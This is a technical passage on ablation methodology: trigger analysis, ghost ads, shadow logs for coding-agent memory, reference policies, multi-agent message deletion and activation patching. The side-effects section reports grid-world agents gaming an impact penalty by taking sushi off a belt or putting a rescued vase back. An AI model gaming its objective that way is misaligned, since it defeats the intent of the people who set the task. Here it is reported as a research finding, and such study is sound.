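The warning cuts repeated mistakes by 20 percentage points on the prompts where it appears, and by 1 point over all prompts, assuming it has no effect on the others. Without the log, the experimenter would have only the bottom row, which covers all prompts. The 95% confidence interval for that row runs from 1.7 points more mistakes with the warning to 3.7 points fewer, so the warning might do nothing. For the 50 triggered prompts, the interval runs from 5 to 35 points fewer, which excludes zero.

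Comparing all runs is still the right choice when a component acts before its trigger occurs. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, ran 99 tasks three times with memory and three times without. The agent solved 27, 29 and 26 tasks with memory and 23, 26 and 25 without it, averaging 27.6% and 24.9%. The memory module shows the agent a record of related past work after the first test that genuinely fails, but the agent has already read a retrieved document as its first action. That document may affect whether a test fails, so the comparison should not be limited to runs with a failed test. A log of failures would suit a comparison between two versions that share the document and differ only in the later record.

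### Ghost ads

Online advertisers face this problem on a much larger scale. They want to know what people would have bought without an advertisement, but most people assigned to a campaign never see it. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, note that the share who do can be 3% or less. Comparing everyone assigned to the campaign with everyone held out of it is valid, but the purchases of people who never see the advertisement add only noise.

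An older remedy was to show the control group an unrelated ad, often for a charity, and compare the people who saw it with those who saw the real ad. INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales* reports a retail experiment that used such "control ads" to identify the people who would have seen the retailer's ads. The advertiser or the platform has to pay for the space, and the charity ad must reach the same kinds of people as the real one.

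That condition fails once the delivery system optimises for clicks. Johnson and colleagues imagine a luxury shoe company whose control group sees ads for a sea turtle charity. The system learns who clicks on each ad, then shows the shoe ad mostly to fashion lovers and the charity ad mostly to nature lovers. Suppose the shoe ad has no effect, and 10% of fashion lovers and 1% of nature lovers would buy the shoes anyway. Suppose also that fashion lovers make up 80% of the people who see the shoe ad and 20% of those who see the charity ad, with nature lovers making up the rest. Then 8.2% of the first audience and 2.8% of the second buy shoes, so the ad appears to nearly triple sales.

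Later evidence from Meta shows how common such differences are. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of them Meta employees, examined 181,890 tests that compared one campaign with another. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics. In 3,204 tests where the control group went through the same delivery process and the system removed the ad just before display, the share was 0.16%.

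A ghost ad is a log entry marking when an advertiser's ad would have appeared to someone in the control group. The platform auctions each ad space on a page. For a control user, it runs a simulated auction that includes the advertiser, records whether the advertiser would have won, and shows the ad that wins without the advertiser.

| Method | What the control group sees | Whom the analyst compares | Main weakness |
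|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone | The next-best ad | Everyone assigned to either arm | Noise from people the ad never reaches |
| Charity ad | A charity ad | People who saw either ad | Optimised delivery picks different audiences |
| Ghost ad | The next-best ad | People who saw the ad and people who would have | The platform must know when the ad would have appeared |

The next-best ad is also a better baseline for an advertiser deciding whether to advertise, because it may come from a competitor. A charity ad keeps competitors out of the space, so the comparison misses any sales the advertiser would have lost to a competitor's ad.

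Platforms often can't be sure whether an ad would have appeared. A website may refuse an ad because the bid is below a secret minimum, or because a browser can't display it. In the treatment arm, the platform learns about the refusal and can leave that user out, but in the control arm it never offers the ad, so it can't tell which users to leave out. People who saw the ad are therefore a different group from control users for whom the ad won a simulated auction.

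Predicted ghost ads avoid this by running the same simulated auction, with the advertiser included, for users in both arms. The platform logs the prediction before it holds the real auction, and the analyst compares everyone with a logged prediction, whether or not the ad finally appeared. Let $G = 1$ if the simulation predicts the ad, $T = 1$ for the treatment arm, and $X = 1$ if the ad really appears. The effect of seeing the ad is then

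$$\frac{E[Y \mid G=1, T=1] - E[Y \mid G=1, T=0]}{\Pr(X=1 \mid G=1, T=1)}$$

The denominator corrects for users who were predicted to see the ad but didn't. If only 90% of predicted users saw it, a difference of 9 sales per 1,000 predicted users would mean a difference of 10 per 1,000 users who saw it.

Johnson and colleagues tried this on a sporting-goods retailer's campaign to win back people who had browsed its site. The simulation predicted an ad for 566,377 users, of whom 70.06% were in the treatment arm, against a planned 70%. Of the treated users with a prediction, 99.9% saw an ad. In their 2016 draft, they report that the campaign increased site visits by 17.2%, sales by 10.8%, and the number of people who visited at least once by 26.6%. The variance of these estimates was between 5.9 and 16.4 times smaller than when they counted everyone, including users with no predicted ad. By then,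 Google was recording over 100 million predicted ghost ads a day. In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's network and found median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions such as purchases.

An agent's memory module can have the same gap between deciding to warn and delivering the warning. If a warning takes too long to compute, the agent may go ahead without it. The experimenter should then compare the two arms on prompts where the module decided to warn, and should not compare delivered warnings in one arm with intended warnings in the other.

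### From triggered prompts to all prompts

Companies that test changes to websites call this kind of comparison trigger analysis. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe its use at Microsoft for search features that affect few users, including some that affect less than 0.1% of traffic. In the control arm, the system logs when the feature would have appeared. Engineers call this counterfactual logging. In causal terms, the log directly identifies a principal stratum if the treatment can't change who triggers the feature.

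To convert the effect among triggered units into an effect over everyone, the analyst multiplies it by the share that triggered:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \Delta_{\text{triggered}} \times \frac{N_{\text{triggered}}}{N}$$

For the memory warnings, 20 points × 50/1,000 is 1 point. The interval shrinks in the same proportion, to between about 0.2 and 1.8 points, far narrower than the interval from counting all 1,000 prompts.

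The extra precision comes from assuming that the warning has no effect on the other 950 prompts. Deng and Hu recommend testing this by comparing the untriggered data in the two arms, but that test is weak in a small experiment. If the module raised the mistake rate on those prompts by 1 percentage point, it would cause 9.5 mistakes and cancel nearly all of the 10 it prevented. The test could easily miss this, because its uncertainty is about 2.7 points either way. The experimenter needs a reason from the experiment's design to believe the assumption, such as the agent receiving identical text whenever the trigger doesn't fire.

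The formula works for totals, such as mistakes per prompt, but can fail for averages of ratios. Deng and Hu give an example with two users of a search engine. One has two sessions, and the feature saves 100 milliseconds in one of them, an average of 50 per session. The other has ten sessions, and the feature saves 20 milliseconds in one, an average of 2. The true average over both users is 26 milliseconds. The formula multiplies the average saving in triggered sessions, 60, by the average share of sessions that triggered, 30%, and gets 18. This is too low because the user who triggers the feature in a larger share of sessions also saves more time when it triggers. Weighting each user's triggered result by that user's own trigger rate before averaging within each arm corrects the error.

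The analyst also has to decide how much of the session to count after a trigger. A warning that stays in the agent's conversation can affect later prompts, so the comparison should include everything from the first trigger to the end of the session. If the warning disappears after one turn, counting only that turn is more precise, but the agent may have changed a file or a plan because of the warning, and that change could affect later turns.

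Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, explain how Spotify applies the idea to search. The system sends each query to both the old and the new model, and keeps only the queries where the results differ. They advise treating the triggered effect mainly as evidence of direction, because people who reach a feature differ from those who don't. The diluted figure is the relevant one for a decision about the whole product.

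### An agent-memory ablation registered in advance

Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, applies a shadow run to the memory of Claude Code, a coding agent that had worked with one developer for eight months on a codebase of 633,000 lines. Early in the project, in three consecutive sessions, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed. The memory module now detects prompts that express an intention to build, investigate or decide something. If a prompt shares enough rare words with a stored record, the module can insert a warning not to rebuild what exists.

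Helwig registered the ablation on August 30, 2026, before running it. For 14 days, the module will insert nothing, but it will keep running its detection and relevance checks and will log each suppressed insertion as "would-have-fired". An incident counts if one of these records names an existing subsystem and the session then starts building an overlapping one. The developer and the agent will score the overlap without seeing each other's judgments. Helwig will compare the rate of incidents per relevant prompt with the rate in the 14 days before the ablation.

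The decision rules are also fixed. The result supports the warnings if the fortnight without them has at least two incidents and the earlier fortnight has fewer at a comparable volume of work. It counts against them if no incident occurs despite at least five records of warnings that would have fired. Any other outcome is inconclusive. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

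The protocol keeps the denominator and rightly doesn't count a delivered warning as a prevented mistake. But it covers only one deployment, and the order of the two fortnights isn't random. The developer will know that the warnings are off and may check for existing code more carefully. The rule for support is also lenient. If incidents occurred at random at an average of two a fortnight, with or without warnings, the results would count as support about 36% of the time.

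There may be too few triggers to reach the other threshold. In ten days of August, the module inserted text on three real prompts, but two were automatic messages that it now skips. Without those two, a fortnight at the same rate would yield one or two records. Activity on those days was about a sixth of the usual level, so a normal fortnight might yield eight. Randomly switching the warnings on or off for each session, over a longer period, would protect the comparison from changes in workload and make the result easier to interpret.

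### How a shadow log goes wrong

A shadow component still takes time and may affect the rest of the system. When Helwig's module searched its records, the search took a median of 2.5 seconds and once took 10.3. If both arms include this delay, the comparison measures what the warnings add but doesn't show whether the module is worth its delay. A shadow planner that calls tools can do more damage, by editing files or using up a limited number of requests. To detect such effects, the experimenter can add a small third arm in which the component doesn't run. If runs in that arm differ from the shadow runs in speed, files or results, the shadow component is affecting the system.

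Delay can also change which users trigger. Schultzberg and Ankargren describe a new page element that loads slowly, so impatient users leave before they scroll down to it. The treatment arm then logs fewer triggers, and the users who do trigger are more patient than those in the control arm. At Spotify, badly designed rules for whom to include are the most common cause of unequal groups.

The two arms can also log different numbers of warnings when the trigger depends on what the component did earlier. Helwig's module limits repeated warnings within a session. Suppose the limit is one warning per session, and each of 100 sessions contains three occasions for a warning. The intact arm logs 100 warnings. If the limit counts only warnings that the agent saw, the shadow arm never reaches it and logs 300. The experimenter can count suppressed warnings toward the limit, but the sessions will still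 diverge, because an agent that never saw the warning may repeat the mistake and meet the trigger again.

Johnson and colleagues found the same drift in advertising. People who bought something left the retailer's campaign, so a successful ad reduced the number of later ads. The first predicted ad was similar in both arms on every measure they tested, including the website, the format and the predicted chance of a click, but averages over all predicted ads differed significantly. So they used the first predicted ad to decide whom to compare, and counted all of those people's later purchases. For an agent, the equivalent is to select sessions by their first logged trigger and count mistakes from that point to the end of the session. Over a longer ablation, even first triggers can drift, because Helwig's module stores each session's transcript and may draw on it in the next session.

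Sometimes only one arm has a log, for instance because someone switched off the whole module in the other, or because users must opt in to a feature and the control group never gets the offer. With the numbers above, an analyst might then compare the 10% mistake rate on the 50 triggered prompts in the intact arm with the 11% rate on all 1,000 prompts in the other arm. The warning would look almost useless because the 50 prompts were much harder than average.

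If the warning affects only triggered prompts, dividing the overall difference by the trigger rate gives a valid estimate, 1 point ÷ 5% = 20 points. But this also multiplies the noise by 20, so the interval runs from 34 points more mistakes to 74 points fewer. In *Zero to Hero*, Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) recover some of the lost precision at Airbnb. They use the arm with a log to learn which users tend not to trigger, then weight the other arm to resemble those users. Since the treatment can't affect them, any difference between the two groups is noise, and the analyst can subtract a suitable multiple of it from the overall result. In one real experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The method works only if the weighting makes the groups comparable, which they test by checking that the difference averages zero.

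Unequal trigger rates are the simplest warning sign for all of these faults. With 1,000 prompts per arm, a difference of 50 triggers against 80 is unlikely to be chance, but 50 against 65 could plausibly be chance, so a small experiment can miss a real imbalance. Equal rates don't rule out a fault, because a component can prevent some triggers and cause as many others. For agents, the experimenter can run a stricter check on the opening prompt of each session, which the component hasn't yet influenced. They can feed the saved opening prompts from both arms through one copy of the trigger, starting from the same stored memory, and confirm that it fires on exactly the prompts logged as triggers.

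## Choosing a reference policy for an agent

A shadow run compares the agent with what the removed component would have done. Some questions need a different standard. The component may no longer run at all, or the experimenter may want to know whether the agent behaves sensibly, which is not the same as whether it agrees with its old planner. The experimenter can then judge both arms by a reference policy, and define the behaviour as the average distance between the agent's actions and the reference's:

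$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t,\ \rho(s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\rho(s_t)$ is the action the reference would have taken in the same state, and $d$ is a distance from 0 for the same action to 1 for a completely different one. If $d$ can only be 0 or 1, $D$ is the share of steps on which the agent departs from the reference. As long as $\rho$ doesn't use the planner, every term in the formula is still defined after the planner is removed.

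The experimenter has to decide when two actions count as the same. Two searches for one invoice in different words should probably match, while two payments of different amounts should not. Language-model agents also choose partly at random, so mismatched actions don't always mean that the policies differ. If an agent in some state searches 70% of the time and reads a file 30% of the time, two runs from that state will choose different actions 42% of the time. To avoid counting this randomness as a departure from the reference, the experimenter can sample both policies several times in each state and compare their action probabilities. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It is 0 between the agent and an identical copy, and 0.2 between the agent and a reference that chooses each action half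 the time.

### Candidates for the reference

The simplest reference policy does nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give their agents an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If the distance compares actions, it only measures how busy the agent is, so an agent that stalls without its planner will have an excellent score. Inaction is a more useful reference when the distance compares the resulting states of the world, such as which files still exist.

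To measure how much the ablation changed, an experimenter can use a frozen copy of the full system as the reference. At every step of an ablated run, the experimenter gives the copy the current state and logs the action it would have taken. The copy won't always choose the same action in the same state, so the experimenter should sample it twice at each step. The rate at which the two samples differ shows how much of the disagreement between the copy and the ablated system is noise. This reference can't reveal an improvement, because every change counts as a departure. The copy also contains the removed component, so it needs the same precautions as a shadow run.

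A simple default module avoids that dependence. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, which all run on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, by default. They test all 16 combinations of keeping each module on the default or switching it to another model. They then credit each module with its Shapley value, a measure from game theory, which here is a weighted average of the gains from switching that module across the combinations of the other three.

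Every condition in that study has a planner, so every outcome that needs a plan has a value. But a score of zero means that the new model's version of a module did no better than the small model's version, not that the agent could work without that module. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, reflection scored −0.008 on tasks in a computer terminal. A reader who took this for an ordinary ablation might remove the reflection module, although the experiment never ran an agent without one.

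The scores also depend on the choice of default. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked how many pairs of tested models kept the same order. The order held for 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. They conclude that the method is robust for most modules. Reflection is an exception, since two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs.

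A default module can also act as a reference policy in the strict sense. The small model then proposes an action at every step of both arms, but its proposals are not executed. When the agent departs from them, it is doing something a basic version wouldn't, which may well be an improvement.

To learn whether a departure was good or bad, the experimenter can sample an alternative action and see where it leads. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this with agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking claims. They return to a saved decision point, run the agent's action in one branch and an alternative in another, and let the same frozen policy finish both. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, the value of the decision is

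$$\Delta(h,a) = Q(h,a) - E_{a' \sim r_h}\big[Q(h,a')\big]$$

where $Q$ is the average final score after an action, and $r_h$ is the rule for drawing alternatives. The rule may use only what came before the action. Suppose three actions are possible, with a 60%, 20% and 10% chance of leading to a complete answer, and the agent takes the 20% one. If the rule draws all three with equal odds, the reference averages 30% and the decision scores −10 points. If a helper model looks at the agent's action first and proposes something slightly worse, the reference is 10%, and the same poor decision scores +10. In an ablation, a judge who reads each agent's action before deciding what it should have done would in effect give the two arms different references.

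| Reference | What a departure means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The agent acted, or changed something | Stalling looks like good behaviour |
| Frozen copy of the full system | The ablation changed the action | Improvements count as departures |
| Simple default module | A basic version would have acted differently | Results vary with the default |
| Sampled alternative action | The agent passed up another option, whose result shows which was better | Every comparison needs extra runs |

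### Where the reference branches off

When the reference is inaction and the distance compares states of the world, the experimenter must also decide when the inaction begins. This choice has received the most attention in research on side effects, where researchers try to train agents that don't disturb their surroundings unnecessarily. Krakovna and colleagues subtracted from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the current state and a baseline state. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

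One baseline is the agent's starting state. In the test for it, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. Under two of the three types of penalty, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent this, although it could have reached the goal in the same number of steps without interfering.

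Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Under a sixth version, it sometimes did.

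The remaining baseline assumes that the agent did everything it actually did except its last action. Each action counts once, when it happens, and under all eight versions the agent left the vase safely off the belt. However, this baseline doesn't capture delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, its place on the belt is part of the baseline, so it breaks in both the actual world and the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward with no further action and compare the two futures. They include every later step, with less weight on distant ones, because comparing the futures at a single moment would leave out anything that happens afterwards.

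In an ablation, the agent doesn't usually train on the score, so it has no incentive to put the vase back. The score is still wrong in the same places:

| Baseline | Error in the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Counts changes that other people made | Colleagues edit files while the agent works |
| Inaction from the start | Counts finished work as a lasting disturbance | The agent repairs a broken backup job |
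| Inaction from the previous step | Misses effects that come later | The agent schedules a job that deletes files overnight |

If removing the planner halves the number of repairs, the ablated agent will look less disruptive when the reference policy is inaction from the start. A team that keeps whichever version has the lower disruption score will then select for agents that leave work undone, even though no agent was trained on the score.

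An agent should sometimes undo its own work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the baseline is inaction from the previous step and the penalty includes predicted future effects, the agent is penalised for the vase as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty. An agent that closes the door therefore gets the same penalty for the vase as one that leaves it open. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo actions that were only a means to its goal, such as opening the door, and keep the intended results of the task, such as saving the vase on the conveyor belt. They found no baseline that makes this distinction. An experimenter who knows the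 tasks can make it by hand, by listing the intended results and leaving them out of the distance.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car would get no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that starting the inaction earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. A better reference would follow the road, but somebody who understands driving has to write it. Stopping a software agent halfway through transferring a customer database may likewise lock everyone out, so a fairer reference would finish the current transfer and then stop.

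Even with a sensible reference, the distance can be useless if almost any action maximizes it. One penalty in the grid worlds depended only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state, so it was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. A measure of how many states had become harder to reach differed between the two cases. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in environments where small disturbances grow. Conversations are such an environment, since an extra sentence can change the wording of everything after it. The experimenter should compare a few outcomes that matter, such as deleted files or money spent, rather than whole transcripts.

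### When the two arms meet different states

If the reference chooses its action from the agent's current state, both arms are compared against the same rule, but in different situations. Suppose an agent departs from the reference in 10% of easy states and 60% of hard ones, with or without its planner. If the planner helps the agent avoid hard states, the ablated agent will meet them more often, and so depart from the reference more often overall.

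| | Full system | Ablated system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard states | 20% | 60% |
| Departures in easy states | 10% | 10% |
| Departures in hard states | 60% | 60% |
| Departures overall | 20% | 40% |

The overall rate doubles, although the agent's behaviour is the same in every type of state. If $\mu(s)$ is the share of steps in states of type $s$ and $\bar d(s)$ is the average distance there, with subscript 1 for the full system and 0 for the ablated one, the difference between the arms splits into two parts:

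$$D_0 - D_1 = \sum_s \big[\mu_0(s) - \mu_1(s)\big]\,\bar d_1(s) \;+\; \sum_s \mu_0(s)\,\big[\bar d_0(s) - \bar d_1(s)\big]$$

The left-hand sum comes from the change in the mix of states, and the right-hand sum comes from a change in conduct. In the example, the change in the mix accounts for all 20 points.

The 40% figure is what a company would see if it ran the agent without its planner. To find out whether the planner changes the agent's behaviour in a given situation, the experimenter has to hold the situations constant.

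The experimenter can test both versions of the agent on a common set of states. This involves saving states from both arms, restoring each one for both versions, and recording a single action from each. Any planner's notes should be deleted from the saved states first. If half the states come from each arm, 40% of them are hard and both versions depart in 30% of cases. If the two versions do behave differently, the size of the gap depends on the choice of states. If the ablated agent had departed in 80% of hard states, its departure rate would have been 4 points higher than the full system's on the full system's mix of states, and 12 points higher on its own mix.

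An experimenter who cannot restore the states can reweight the existing logs. To match the full system's mix, each easy step in the ablated arm counts $80/40 = 2$ times and each hard step $20/60 = 1/3$ times, which brings the ablated rate back to 20%. Unequal weights reduce precision, so 100 ablated steps give about as much information as 60 equally weighted ones. If the ablated agent never reaches some type of state, reweighting cannot correct for the missing data.

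The simplest remedy is to report the rates by type of state, next to the number of steps of each type. Readers can then see both that the agent's conduct within each type is stable and that its mix of states is worse. Reporting by type and reweighting both depend on good labels. Agents rarely meet the same state twice, so the types have to be broad, and the "hard" states in one arm may still be harder than those in the other. The labels should also be based on the situation alone. If a state is labelled "hard" because the agent made a mistake there, the label depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

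### Silence as a reference

When the removed component is a message, doing nothing means sending nothing, and the experimenter has to decide what the receiver gets instead. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied small neural networks that learn to exchange symbols while playing simple games. They say that an agent shows "positive listening" if at least one message $m$ makes it behave differently from an all-zero message:

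$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert > 0$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $\pi$ is its policy, and the distance is between the courses of action it would be expected to follow.

This definition assumes that the network treats a row of zeros as silence. In these games, a real message is a row of zeros with a single 1 in it, and both players act only after both messages have arrived, so a trained player has never had to act without a message. It might choose one action after every real message and a different one after the zeros, and it would then meet the definition even though it ignores what the messages contain. However, the definition never misses an agent that responds to their contents, because if two real messages lead to different behaviour, at least one of them must lead to behaviour that differs from the behaviour after the zeros.

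Lowe and colleagues give the same warning about ablation. Setting a network's messages to zero may make it fail even if the messages held no useful information, because networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. They recommend replacing one real message with another and measuring how much the listener's next action depends on the message. In their games, the players' messages predicted the sender's own next move, which looked like communication. But in 89% of games with two possible moves, and 99.9% of those with eight, this measure of influence was within 2% of its minimum. The messages predicted the sender's moves because the network used the same internal layers to choose both.

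To compare rewards with and without communication, they advise training the agents from scratch in each condition. This avoids giving trained agents an unfamiliar input, but agents trained without a channel may learn to coordinate in another way. The comparison therefore shows how much a designer would gain by including the channel. Removing the channel after training instead shows how much the agents rely on it.

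### Deleting a message or substituting another

The same choice arises for a team of language models. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members read and write a shared record. In the smallest team, a Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem, and an Actor reads it and writes the solution.

Deleting the Reasoner's plan changes what the Actor reads, and Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change. When the plan appears word for word in the Actor's prompt, the total variation distance between prompts with and without the Reasoner is at least $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the Reasoner would have written an empty message. The Reasoner in these teams doesn't write empty messages, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1. The effect on the team's success rate can be anywhere from zero to that distance times the range of success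 rates that different prompts can produce. More runs will make the estimate of this effect more precise but won't shrink the effect, because it is a real difference between two conditions.

Deletion therefore measures the value of having the Reasoner present, rather than the value of the particular plan it wrote. Suppose two agents each write a message that leads their team to succeed 70% of the time, compared with 60% for their usual messages. The success rate is 30% without the first agent's message and 60% without the second's. By deletion, the two messages are worth 40 and 10 points, while by comparison with each agent's usual messages, both are worth 10. The team depends more on the first agent, but both messages were the same improvement over what their agents usually write. Chen and colleagues call the extra 30 points a bias, which is fair if the aim is to find out which messages were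 good, but deletion is the right measure for deciding whether to keep the agent.

Chen and colleagues deleted the Reasoner's message on 150 problems given to a team of three. On the 52 problems where the choice of message strongly influenced the team's answer and changed its success rate, keeping the Reasoner's message raised success by only 2 percentage points on average, but the typical gap on a single problem, in either direction, was 20 points. Some of that gap is noise. If a team succeeds half the time, comparing 16 runs with 4 would show an average gap of about 22 points even if the true difference were zero. Results with an empty message and a fixed placeholder were indistinguishable in this test, so the choice between them mattered less here than it might for Lowe's small networks.

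To value the message itself, Chen and colleagues use counterfactual continuation:

1. Save everything in the shared record up to the point where the agent writes its message.
2. Have a frozen copy of the agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
3. Reset the team to that point, insert one alternative, and let the later agents finish the task. Repeat this several times for each alternative.
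4. Subtract the average success of the other alternatives from the average success of each one.

With $n$ alternatives and the same number of runs for each, the score of message $j$ is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the share of its runs that succeed. If four messages lead to 4, 3, 2 and 1 successes in four runs each, the best scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the worst $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. These scores are rough. When every run has a 50% chance of success, the standard error of each is 0.29.

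Apart from such random error, the method is exact if the saved record is the complete state, meaning that restarting from the record and inserting a message gives the same distribution of results as doing so in the real system at that moment. Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the record includes everything that affects what happens next, such as tool results, memory and the choice of who speaks, this condition holds. If something random is missing but the experimenter can draw it afresh from the right distribution, the results are noisier but still correct on average. If anything else that matters is missing, the results are not guaranteed to be correct. They advise assuming this third case until someone shows otherwise.

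They checked the scores at 100 decision points in the two-agent team. At each one, they ranked four alternative plans using 16 new runs per plan and treated this ranking as the standard. Rankings from four runs per plan had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the standard, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A critic, a model trained on 400 other decision points to predict how well each plan would do, reached only 0.29, and training it on four times as much data did not close the gap. Two independent sets of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so four runs came close to the best result anyone could expect. These averages exclude points where a method rated all four plans equally. The standard comes from the same procedure with more runs, so the high agreement shows that the scores are repeatable. Whether they are correct depends on the record being complete.

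Substituting a different message has little measurable effect when later agents make up for a poor one. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message into two halves and compared the rankings of the messages in each half. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the first agent only restates the problem. Testing the opening message of a long chain may therefore show no difference between alternatives, even though deleting a later agent would ruin the result.

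The other limit is cost, since testing four alternatives with four runs each takes 16 partial runs per decision. Meng and colleagues save money by predicting the value of every decision and rerunning only a random sample. Let $\hat v$ be the prediction, $q$ the probability of a rerun and $v$ the difference that the rerun shows. A decision without a rerun keeps the value $\hat v$, and one with a rerun gets $\hat v + (v - \hat v)/q$. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the rerun shows 0.5, and one decision in five gets a rerun. The corrected value is 2.1 in a fifth of cases and 0.1 in the rest, which averages to the true 0.5. Meng and colleagues tested the correction on 2,000 decisions whose true values they could calculate, and it reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

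### Replaying old logs under new rules

Another method takes less compute because it uses existing logs instead of rerunning the agent without the mechanism. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, built an agent that writes down a condition it wants to bring about, acts, and then has a validator check whether the condition holds. If the check fails, the agent tries again. To estimate the validator's contribution, they took logs of the full system, calculated the share of completed steps whose first attempt had passed the check, and multiplied the original score by that share. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two articles, this lowered the score from 67.2 to an estimated 16.2.

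This method keeps the recorded run and adjusts its score, whereas counterfactual continuation generates everything after the change again. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might later have acted differently without the validator. They expect unchecked errors to spread, so they consider their estimate of the damage optimistic.

The real loss could also be smaller. A first attempt that the validator rejected may have been correct, and an agent can reach the right answer despite one bad step. The calculation also uses the validator's own verdicts to estimate how an agent would have done without it, and those verdicts can be wrong. On HotpotQA, the validator's decision that the goal had been reached agreed with whether the answer was correct in 79% of runs. The 51-point drop therefore depends on the assumption that each rejected first attempt would have lowered the score by a proportional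 amount.

Old logs are enough when the change can't affect anything that happens later, for example when the experimenter applies a new scoring rule to finished runs or removes a message that no later step reads. In other cases, the logs can still supply the predictions for Meng and colleagues' correction. The experimenter uses them to estimate the loss on every task, then keeps those estimates fixed while running the ablated agent on a random sample of tasks. The corrected average is unbiased even if the estimates are poor, but better estimates reduce the number of new runs needed for a precise answer.

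## Choosing what replaces a component inside a neural network

An agent can work without a planner because its prompt can leave out the plan, but a neural network still needs a value in place of any unit that an experimenter deletes. Each layer calculates new numbers from the outputs of earlier layers, and deleting a unit doesn't remove its place in the next layer's formula. The numbers a unit produces on a given input are its activation. Ablating a unit therefore means choosing a value to replace its activation. Researchers call this patching.

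Most of the studies below use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block of neurons that works on each token separately. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total, which later layers read. Setting a head's output to zero removes its contribution from that total. But training has adjusted the later layers to totals that include the head's usual contribution, so its absence can act as a strong signal to them.

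### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be the unit's activation on input $x$, and let $f(x, a)$ be the network's output on $x$ with that activation set to $a$. The normal output is $f(x, A(x))$. Researchers mostly choose among five values for $a$.

| Replacement | Output of the ablated network | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f(x, 0)$ | Fixed in advance |
| Mean | $f(x, E[A(X')])$ | The average activation over a set of inputs |
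| Random other input | $f(x, A(X'))$ | One input $X'$, drawn without regard to $x$ |
| Matched input | $f(x, A(\pi(x)))$ | An input $\pi(x)$ that differs from $x$ in one respect |
| Optimal constant | $f(x, a^*)$ | The constant that does the least damage |

The optimal constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, who define it as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, E\big[L\big(f(X, a),\ f(X, A(X))\big)\big]$$

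$L$ is the loss, which measures how far the ablated output is from the normal one. The constant starts at the mean and is then adjusted in small steps that reduce the loss.

Suppose a unit outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the next step subtracts 10, so that step normally outputs −1 or +1. The table shows how each replacement changes that output, with squared error as the loss.

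| Replacement | Output of the next step | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 101 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Random other input | −1 or +1, whatever the input | 2 |
| Matched input with the other value | Always the wrong one of −1 and +1 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the unit's output with either zero or its mean removes all the information the output carried about the input. But zero also sends the next step a signal ten times as strong as any it normally gets, in the direction that stands for "9". Using zero produces 101 points of error, of which 1 comes from the lost information and 100 from the false signal. The unit would therefore seem about a hundred times as important in an experiment that used zero as in one that used the mean.

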